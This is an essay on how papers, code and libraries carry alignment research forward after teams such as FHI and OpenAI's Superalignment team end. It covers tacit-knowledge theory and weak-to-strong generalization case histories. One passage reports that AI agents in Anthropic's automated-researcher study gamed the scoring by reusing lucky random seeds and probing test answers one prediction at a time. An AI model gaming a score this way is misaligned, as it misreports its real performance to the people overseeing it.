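# Public write-ups and shared tools as institutional memory for alignment research

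## What institutional memory means for alignment research

Institutional memory is knowledge that stays usable after the people who produced it have left. In most organisations it passes by word of mouth. Staff who know why a procedure has an odd extra step tell new staff, who later tell the next ones. That only works if the people leaving overlap with the people arriving. When an employer closes a whole team there may be no overlap, and anyone who wants to continue the work has to start from what the team wrote down or released, or find its former members.

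Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) defines it as work to make AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) describes a misaligned system as one that does not reliably act in ways that promote human intentions and well-being. The two definitions differ slightly, since a user may want something that harms other people, but the daily work is much the same under either. Researchers train or examine models, write about what they find, and release some of the materials.

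The public record of a piece of research is everything about it that an outsider can read, download or run. It excludes a company's internal documents and chat logs, so a company can have a good institutional memory of a project that has no public record. Those who most need the public record are successors, meaning any person, team or AI agent that continues work someone else started.

### Some terms from machine learning

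Alignment researchers mostly study neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Numbers called model weights determine what the function does, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs. The trained weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

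Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Researchers who want to see how a model arrives at an answer need to record its activations, which in practice requires recording software and either the weights or a service that gives access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples.

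Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Researchers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that score well. Researchers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because without one the language model tends to produce strange answers that score highly but that people dislike. They set the size of the penalty by trial and judgement.

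### What a team leaves behind

A team leaves behind prose and artifacts. The prose includes write-ups, such as papers, reports and forum posts, and research agendas, which set out open problems and a plan for working on them. Artifacts are research products other than prose. The two kinds have different uses, and authors tend to leave different things out of each.

| Item | What it can hold | What its authors usually leave out |
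|---|---|---|
| Paper | A claim, with evidence and an outline of the method | Failed attempts, and settings the team tried and dropped |
| Forum post | A claim at an earlier stage, often with readers' objections underneath | Full data, and enough detail to repeat the work |
| Research agenda | A plan, with reasons for it | Who would do the work, and which problems the authors privately thought hopeless |
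| Code | A procedure exact enough for a computer to carry out | Reasons for the choices in it, and sometimes the versions of other software it needs |
| Data | The examples or human judgements behind a result | Instructions to the people who made it, and whatever the team threw away |
| Model weights | The trained model itself, open to new tests | The training data and procedure, which are very hard to work out from the numbers |
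| Shared library | A working tool that many projects can use | Reasons for its design, and plans for who will repair it |

A library here is a package of reusable code, such as code for recording activations. Unlike the other items, it needs a maintainer to fix and update it, because the software it works with keeps changing. Hosted tools run on a server, so they also need someone to pay for it.

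Suppose a team finishes an RLHF project and disperses. A successor can learn from the paper that the method worked and by how much. The code lets them run the same steps if they can get preference data. If the team released its data, they can train a new reward model, but without the rater instructions they can't tell whether a rater who preferred the shorter answer was following a rule or personal taste. With the final weights, they can try the model on questions the team never thought of, even if they couldn't rebuild it. They may still not know how many penalty sizes the team tried before one worked, or what misbehaviour the team saw along the way. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot write down.

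Research teams seldom leave a full set of materials. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that closed in 2024, put up a closing page with links to its books, several dozen key papers, a collection of technical reports and archived snapshots of its old website. Nearly all of this material is prose, as one would expect from a group with many philosophers. The institute's last technical report is an oral history. Research groups rarely produce one, but it was a sensible choice because papers record little about how a group worked. The materials also include a plan, Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance.

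### Teams that have ended

FHI is one of several groups whose closure or break-up raised the question of what work others could continue. The remaining entries all concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.

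- April 2024: FHI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.
- May 2024: Superalignment. OpenAI set the team up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It ended in the week that both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.
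- October 2024: AGI Readiness. This was a policy team that advised on how OpenAI and the wider world should prepare for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced its end along with his own departure, as Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported.
- February 2026: Mission Alignment. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The February date comes from 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*.
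- End of July 2026, disputed: Preparedness. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

The last entry may not belong on the list. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI flatly denied. The technology site Engadget repeated the story, then corrected its article and retitled it *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Engadget now understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads the team. But the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial. The two versions differ less than the headlines suggest. The Next Web treats it as undisputed that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas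 such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI describes separate research leaders who all report to its head of safety. Scandinaro had arrived only in February, so in either version the work lost its leader after about five months.

Only Superalignment was strictly an alignment research team. FHI worked on alignment among many other things, and the other three dealt with policy, the company's mission and risk assessment. Their endings are better evidence of how often such groups break up than of what happens to technical research when they do.

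Superalignment is also the clearest case of unfinished work. When OpenAI announced the team, it admitted that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI, and it promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The team lasted less than a year, and half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power.

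OpenAI has given much the same account each time it ended one of these teams, saying that the work had moved elsewhere in the company. In May 2024 it said that Superalignment's work would be more deeply integrated with its research teams. Brundage wrote that AGI Readiness staff would go to other teams, with the economists reporting to OpenAI's new chief economist. The company said that Mission Alignment's people still did similar work. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under one vice president in July 2026. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the summer's changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

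There is a reasonable case for this. Researchers who change teams keep what they know, and they may be more useful working beside the engineers who build the models. Google and Meta have also spread safety staff across the company. Axios found that all of these companies make that argument, while critics reply that a dedicated team is better at getting resources and being heard. The Next Web adds that after such a split there may be no single team with a complete picture, which bears directly on institutional memory.

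But outsiders cannot check what survives integration, because the handover happens inside the company. Integration also depends on people staying, and many left. Leike went to Anthropic, a rival frontier lab, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to concentrate on safety. Sutskever started a company. By August 2024, Meyer reports, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. In July 2026, five months after the Mission Alignment team ended, its former leader, Joshua Achiam, announced that he was leaving too.

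Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. Salib wrote that OpenAI dissolved it almost instantly when its leaders left. Gulf News' *Dismantling comes as such technology faces increased scrutiny from regulators* gives the company's account, that it had begun moving members into other projects weeks earlier. With several weeks' notice, a team can write up half-finished work and show a colleague where things are, which it probably cannot do in a few days.

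### Record, people or contact

If a line of research continues after its team has ended, strangers may have picked it up from the public record alone (the record explanation). Former members may also have taken it to a new employer (the people explanation), or successors may have used the record while its authors were still around to answer questions (the contact explanation). Much of what follows depends on telling these explanations apart, because they lead to different advice. If the record was enough, it makes sense to pay for better documentation. If former members kept the work going, the money would do more good keeping them employed in the field.

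Good evidence that the written record passed on the knowledge is a successor who got the method working without ever having worked with the authors or consulted them. Author lists, employment histories and acknowledgements can partly show whether there was such contact. A citation is weak evidence of use, since researchers cite papers they have only skimmed. Running the original code, extending the dataset or reproducing the results is much stronger evidence.

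If people carried the knowledge from one project to the next, the new paper may share an author with the old one, or the work may start up at a company shortly after a former team member arrives there, and nowhere else. Direct contact is the hardest to see. An author might explain on a twenty-minute call which script to run first, a detail missing from the public record, and the only sign of it may be a line of thanks at the end of a paper. Questions that authors answer in public, under a forum post or in a library's issue tracker, are easier to find. Private messages mostly leave no trace, so a lack of visible contact is weak evidence that there was none.

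Survival alone does little to distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 90% chance of surviving if its public record is good enough for strangers, and an 80% chance if the record is useless but two former members carry on elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, survival multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who began undecided between the two would end at roughly 53 to 47. Now suppose that a group with no former members and no contact with them gets the project working, which has a 30% chance under the first hypothesis and a 2% chance under the second. This shifts the odds toward the first hypothesis by a factor of 15.

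Counting surviving projects can also mislead because teams that document their work well often have members other employers want to hire, so good records and people who carry the knowledge elsewhere tend to occur together. Teams also rarely write up why they abandoned a project, so the well-known cases are unusually lucky ones.

Staff at AI labs could have read FHI's papers, but the labs also hired people who wrote them, so the two influences are hard to separate. FHI wrote on its closing page that leading AI labs now pursue topics it once struggled to keep alive, and that its alumni will continue the research. Brundage was lead author on one of the institute's key papers, on malicious uses of AI, and then spent more than six years at OpenAI. Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on another, later worked on OpenAI's governance team.

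A document can also outlast a reorganisation while providing almost no evidence of what a stranger could do with it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the written policy that sets such thresholds. If the Financial Times was right, the framework was still in use a month after the team had gone, while if OpenAI was right, the team was still there to apply it. Either way, OpenAI still employed people who knew how to read the framework.

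A project can stop even if it was well documented. Successors may lack the computing power to continue it, or they may have read a clear paper and decided that the idea was wrong.

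## What theory says a written record can carry

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2001) traces the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Polanyi claimed that people know more than they can tell, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers into the fall. For a given lean, the curvature of the turn that keeps the bicycle up is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because nobody can measure angles and speeds quickly enough to use it.

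Later writers disagree mainly about how much tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, and how much can't be learned from any manual. The answer affects whether a team that is about to disband should spend its last month writing.

### Building a laser from papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread between laboratories of the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He then interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Lasers suit this kind of study because it is easy to tell whether someone has learned to build one.

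Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period. The teacher also had to have built a laser. Collins twice heard of people who failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made one.

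In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins describes a laser circuit diagram that showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode, but not how far away the capacitor should be. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold it close. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench, which required a longer lead. The longer lead had more inductance, which slows changes in current, and this kept the laser from working.

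Sometimes even the source laboratory was wrong about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group made one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

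These stories show that the written record failed, but they are weaker evidence that the missing knowledge could not have been written down. The instruction "keep the lead short" would have fixed the capacitor problem. Some scientists also withheld information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

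Collins admits that the laser was an unusually good case for the argument. The field was so new that nobody had learned the skills as a student, and much of the know-how was built into visible objects. By the time Collins wrote, a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory set out to follow it, the staff began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances.

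In a later case, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the measurement in 1999. Collins blames tacit knowledge for at least some of that delay.

### Naur's argument about programs

The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that a program's text leaves out the most important thing, the programmers' theory of the program. This is despite the text being exactly what the computer carries out, which ought to make software easier to hand over than a laser. Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

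1. A useful program has to change, because the work it supports changes.
2. Programmers can usually make a given change in several ways that all produce the right output. Some fit the existing design, and others are patches that weaken it.
3. To choose one that fits, a programmer must see which of the program's existing facilities the new demand resembles.
4. No set of rules captures that resemblance, just as no rules capture what makes two faces or two tunes alike.
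5. Documents therefore cannot pass on the ability to change the program well. Newcomers have to get it by working closely with people who already have it.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves, even if computers go on running it. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", but also wrote, more mildly, that any attempt would be costly and might produce a different theory. He thought a new team would do better to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh.

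The main evidence is the case of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a machine can run. Group A wrote the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on another computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, several of group B's major design proposals ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives, so group B ended up with the compiler it wanted.

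Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of around 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it full time for years diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance, but regularly had problems that the more experienced programmers solved easily.

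The argument is weakest where it moves from the fourth step to the fifth, because a written record can contain examples as well as rules. People learn to recognise a composer's style from recordings without a teacher, and a programmer can read a hundred past changes to a project and get a feel for what its authors thought fitted. Another problem is that Group B, in the compiler case, overlooked things that were in the documentation, so its trouble was in understanding or weighing them, not that they couldn't be written down. Neither case includes a comparison team with better documents or more time.

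*Holding A Theory*, a reply on the blog codepoetics, accepts much of this but argues that the program itself transmits part of the theory, in traces a reader can follow. The post says that language models are very good at following these traces but tend to extend programs in ways that don't fit, because they lack the theory. That criticism will probably become outdated sooner than the praise, since it depends on how good the models were when the post was written.

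How far Naur is right probably depends on the size of the program. Suppose one person writes a 600-line library for recording a network's activations and then leaves. The library will need changes as the software around it changes, so Naur's first step holds, but there are few ways to make each change. A newcomer can read all of it in a day, try a fix and check at once whether the recorded numbers are right. If the design becomes messy, rewriting the library might take a week, which is what Naur recommends anyway.

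Suppose a team leaves behind 150,000 lines of code for training models with RLHF, and the next team finds a line that limits the reward model's scores to a fixed range. The line may be left over from an old experiment, or it may keep training stable. Deleting it breaks no automated test, and the harm, if any, appears only after an expensive training run, when it's easy to mistake for bad luck. Naur's argument is strongest for code like this.

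But Naur accepts that dead programs still produce useful results, so a successor who only wants to check the published result can run the program unchanged. Outsiders have also done the harder task of rebuilding OpenAI's early RLHF code, which is difficult to reconcile with the strict version of Naur's claim.

### Skills that nobody practises

If skills pass only from person to person, a long enough break should destroy them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply this idea to nuclear weapons, which most people assume the world can never unlearn how to make. They argue that widely copied documents will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice. After a gap of perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the technology, which might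 be no easier than it was the first time.

Part of the two sociologists' evidence is that experts badly underestimated how hard the original work would be. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

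MacKenzie and Spinardi give a fuller account in a chapter of *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. New designers, even those with a background in the right physics, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

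The history of how the weapons spread is harder to interpret. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American design from a spy, yet took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. They also had to build a whole industry to make the materials, so nobody can say how much of that time they spent on design. A second American laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents but a strained relationship with the staff there, and its first tests failed. Livermore had also chosen not to copy Los Alamos, which may explain the failures just as well. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, even though most had little personal contact with earlier teams. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view.

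They add other qualifications. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress judgement that only testing could train, but the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Machines and commercial software now do some of what people once did by hand, and other industries keep related skills alive. Successors also know that the task is possible, which keeps them from giving up too early and from trying every approach at once.

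These qualifications matter more for alignment research. An abandoned method for training a reward model relies mostly on skills that thousands of machine learning engineers use every week. A short paper reporting that the method worked may help a successor a good deal, even if it explains the method badly, because the successor would know the method is worth trying.

### How fast organisations forget

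MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate a rate of loss, but economists have. Organisational forgetting is a fall in what an organisation can do because it has lost knowledge, as opposed to staff or equipment. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) looked for it in American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. They modelled each yard's knowledge like this:

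K_t = λK_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

K_t is the stock of knowledge at the start of month t, counted in ships, and K_(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. The last term, q_(t−1), is the number of ships the yard built in the previous month, which adds to the stock because people learn by building. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives a month. If λ is 1, the yard loses no knowledge and K is the total number of ships it has built, as in an ordinary learning curve. If the yard stops building, q is zero and the stock shrinks to λⁿK after n months.

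*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes a passage by Hidalgo that gives two estimates of how fast organisations lose knowledge. Argote and her co-authors estimated a loss of about 15% to 25% a month, while Thompson later estimated 3% to 6%. The total losses implied by these rates diverge quickly once work stops.

| Loss per month | λ | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
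|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 6% | 0.94 | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| 3% | 0.97 | 91% | 83% | 69% |

At a λ of 0.75, a yard with a hundred ships' worth of knowledge would have about three ships' worth left after a year. Its productivity would fall by a smaller proportion. If each doubling of K cuts the labour needed per ship by a fifth, each halving raises it by a quarter. Falling to 3% means halving the stock about five times, so a ship would take about three times as many hours as before.

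The higher figures have not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours for a while, and without that correction the extra hours can be mistaken for forgetting. Thompson found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

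The same question arises in aircraft manufacturing. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes work by Nickelsburg and Pilarski, economists who had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. They asked whether workers and managers really forget when production slows, or whether other disruptions raise costs.

Even a reliable λ would not show where the knowledge had been kept. Argote and her co-authors found that hiring and firing explained little of the change in the yards' productivity, so whatever was lost did not simply leave with the workers. In *Organizational Memory*, James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) listed five places where an organisation keeps what it knows: individuals, culture, procedures (which they called transformations), the structure of roles, and the physical workplace. They also included external archives, which are outside sources, such as former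 employees, that hold some of the organisation's past.

When a company closes a research team, it breaks up the team's roles and culture at once, but some procedures survive as code. Walsh and Ungson count both the public record and former members as external archives, so their list does not help to show whether knowledge survives through the record or through the people.

### Unwritten or unwritable

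Some economists doubt that much knowledge is impossible to write down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that when people call knowledge tacit, they usually mean that nobody has codified it, or put it into words, symbols or code that someone else can use. They argue that whether anyone codifies it depends on the costs and benefits. They also point out that a group may share a manual so familiar that nobody mentions it any more, and an observer can easily mistake what the group knows for knowledge that was never written down.

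This view came out of a wider programme, the "new economics of science" of the 1990s. In the introduction to a handbook on knowledge in economics, Arena writes that the programme equated information with codified knowledge and treated it as a commodity, which other economists did not accept.

Research teams often leave knowledge unwritten because the person who would have to record it doesn't benefit. Suppose a researcher would need 40 hours to write down the reason for every setting in a training script, and three later groups would each save 30 hours by reading it, for a total of 90. But the researcher starts a new job next month and would get none of that time back, so the notes never get written. The knowledge could be written down, and a funder who paid for the 40 hours would get the document.

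The older literature already contains a reply. Collins notes that even the instructions for solving an equation depend on knowing how to use the letter x. The letter means the same thing in chalk and in print, but it may stand for a different number in the next problem. Anyone who tried to write out all such rules would never finish. Naur makes a similar point with an argument from Ryle. People can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well meant following further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on forever.

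This shows that every document depends on some skill in the reader, though not that the skill is rare. Many thousands of people, including new engineers at AI labs, already know how to read a training script. Authors have to write down whatever their likely successors don't already know, which may be a short list for an engineer in the same field and a hopelessly long one for a philosopher. They also have to guess what belongs on the list. The laboratory that worried about electrode tolerances guessed wrong, and with a bigger documentation budget, it might only have written more equations.

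Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in the book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The first is things that people could say but don't, because of secrecy or because it never occurs to them. The second is bodily skill. The third, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Reviewing the book, Taber (2013) explains that the craft knowledge that sometimes limits transfers between laboratories is supposed to be an example of the collective kind. The capacitor lead is a poor example of that kind, because a single sentence would have been enough to explain it.

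### Predictions for papers, code and libraries

The theories of Collins and of Cowan and his co-authors make different predictions about how much a more detailed paper helps. If Collins is right, strangers who try a new technique from the paper alone will mostly fail, and added detail will help them less than a visit or a phone call. If Cowan and his co-authors are right, strangers should succeed more often as papers become more detailed, even without personal contact. Both theories predict that a brief conference paper will be inadequate, so failures from brief papers cannot show which theory is right. A stranger's success from a very detailed paper would be more informative.

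Released code removes part of the laser problem, because a program can be copied exactly. Someone rebuilding a laser can put the capacitor in the wrong place. Even if the team also released its data and listed the software versions it used, Naur would expect strangers to run the code successfully but extend it badly, adding patches that conflict with its design until someone started again from scratch. A research codebase that kept its structure through years of extension by strangers would be good evidence against this prediction.

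For shared libraries, the handover between maintainers should matter most. Naur's theory supports having the old and new maintainers work together for a period. It also implies that a library's good condition a year after its founder left is weak evidence that the handover worked, since the compiler Naur describes took about ten years to deteriorate to its final state.

The forgetting estimates imply different outcomes for a library that sits idle. If a quarter of the knowledge disappears each month, a maintainer who returns after a year should struggle almost as much as a newcomer. If the rate is zero, as Thompson suggests it may be, the same maintainer should still know the code, and most of the repair work will come from changes in other software. The library no longer runs in either case, but how quickly its old maintainer can fix it would help show which estimate is closer.

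## Case histories: research that continued after its team ended

Collins's lasers and Naur's compiler are cases from outside AI research. In AI research, at least three lines of work continued after their original teams broke up: a method from OpenAI's Superalignment team, the Circuits work on image networks, and the research of the Future of Humanity Institute. All three teams published a good deal, but some of their members also continued the work elsewhere, so the useful evidence is what people who had never belonged to the teams managed to do.

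### Weak-to-strong generalization

The Superalignment team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023, five months before the team ended. The researchers asked how people could supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably check whether the code was safe to run. The researchers had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a large, strong model in place of the superhuman system.

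1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best the large model could be expected to do.

The student might simply copy its teacher's mistakes. But a large model may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, in which case even faulty labels could be enough to indicate which task to do. If the student ends up better than its teacher, that is weak-to-strong generalization, and the authors measured how far it went:

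performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has made up 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5, so scores from different models and datasets are hard to compare.

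With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to give more weight to the student's own predictions. The change amounts to rounding the student's prediction to yes or no, then averaging it with the teacher's label. If the teacher gives a statement a 0.4 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.9, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and with equal weights the training target becomes 0.7. The student did much worse at reward modelling, where it learned from OpenAI's internal data on which ChatGPT answers people prefer. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper, the training change did not work on that data.

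OpenAI released code along with the paper. The SourceForge page for a mirror of the code describes tools for fine-tuning language models on yes-or-no tasks, with a choice of training objectives and a separate module for image models. The code gives results qualitatively similar to the paper's. OpenAI kept the preference data and the GPT-4 models private, so outsiders could try the method but could not repeat the main experiments.

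OpenAI also funded follow-up research. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for work on aligning superhuman systems and listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its topics. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Burns (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given a few days before the paper came out, also mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but that money went into the grants instead. The grants complicate the evidence a little, because researchers funded by OpenAI may also have received its advice.

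#### Outsiders with open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the method on two models that anyone can download, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. They based their code partly on OpenAI's. The student beat its teacher on each of 21 datasets. The team excluded four other datasets because all the models got nearly everything right on them.

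EleutherAI's attempts to improve on the basic method mostly failed. OpenAI's confidence adjustment did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset. In OpenAI's experiments the adjustment had helped mainly with larger models, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. EleutherAI had some trouble comparing them because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The team assumed about 2 trillion parameters to find the part of OpenAI's chart that matched its own small models.

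This is fairly good evidence for the record explanation, since a different group ran the experiment on different models and found the main effect. The two groups were connected, though, through Leo Gao, one of the paper's twelve authors, who had earlier co-founded EleutherAI.

Many others worked on the problem, whether or not they used the code. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps and uses PGR, as did several papers before it. The references in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) include work on image models, reasoning, trustworthiness, debate between models and misleading correlations in the data. Researchers have also tried to explain mathematically why a student can outperform its teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) divides the earlier theory into studies of very simple models and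 abstract frameworks that leave out how models train. It analyzes how a reward model is learned, and assumes that the student has already learned something about the task in earlier training.

Adopting a paper's experimental set-up and its measure is much stronger evidence of use than citing it. The idea was also unusually easy to pass on. Burns and colleagues pointed out that researchers could use any pair of models, needed no human participants and would get results quickly. Fine-tuning is a common skill, so a reader could learn from a few pages what to do and how to score it. Collins's laser builders could not learn enough from written accounts alone.

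#### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is harder to classify. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted to know whether AI agents could do alignment research with little human help. They chose weak-to-strong generalization because performance gap recovered (PGR) gives every idea a clear score. Two of them first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the teacher's labels. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23, on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers, with a half-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student.

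Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, or about 800 agent-hours in total. They started with the researchers' versions of the earlier methods and shared findings and code with each other. Their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. People still gave each agent a vague suggestion to start from, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

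The 0.97 should be treated with some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. One tried many random starting points for training, kept the one that happened to score best and built on it. Agents also worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the scores on data the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence. Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human researchers' best method scored about half as much. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse.

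Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the base model only for a one-word choice between A and B drew too little information from it. The shorter account describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical one describes it as one of their best and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs in production.

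Two of the study's five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also co-written the 2023 paper while at OpenAI. Leike co-led Superalignment, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*, and Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* lists weak-to-strong generalization among Kirchner's earlier work. When Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted an announcement that the new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". The April 2026 study combines all three topics. The other three authors, including both lead authors, had not worked on the OpenAI paper.

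The experiment required no private knowledge from OpenAI. The models and preference data were public, and EleutherAI had already shown that another group could get the basic method working. So the public record was probably enough to pass on the method. It does much less to explain why Anthropic was still spending money on this problem more than two years later. Leike's move is the obvious explanation, since continuing the work also required someone with a budget who thought it mattered.

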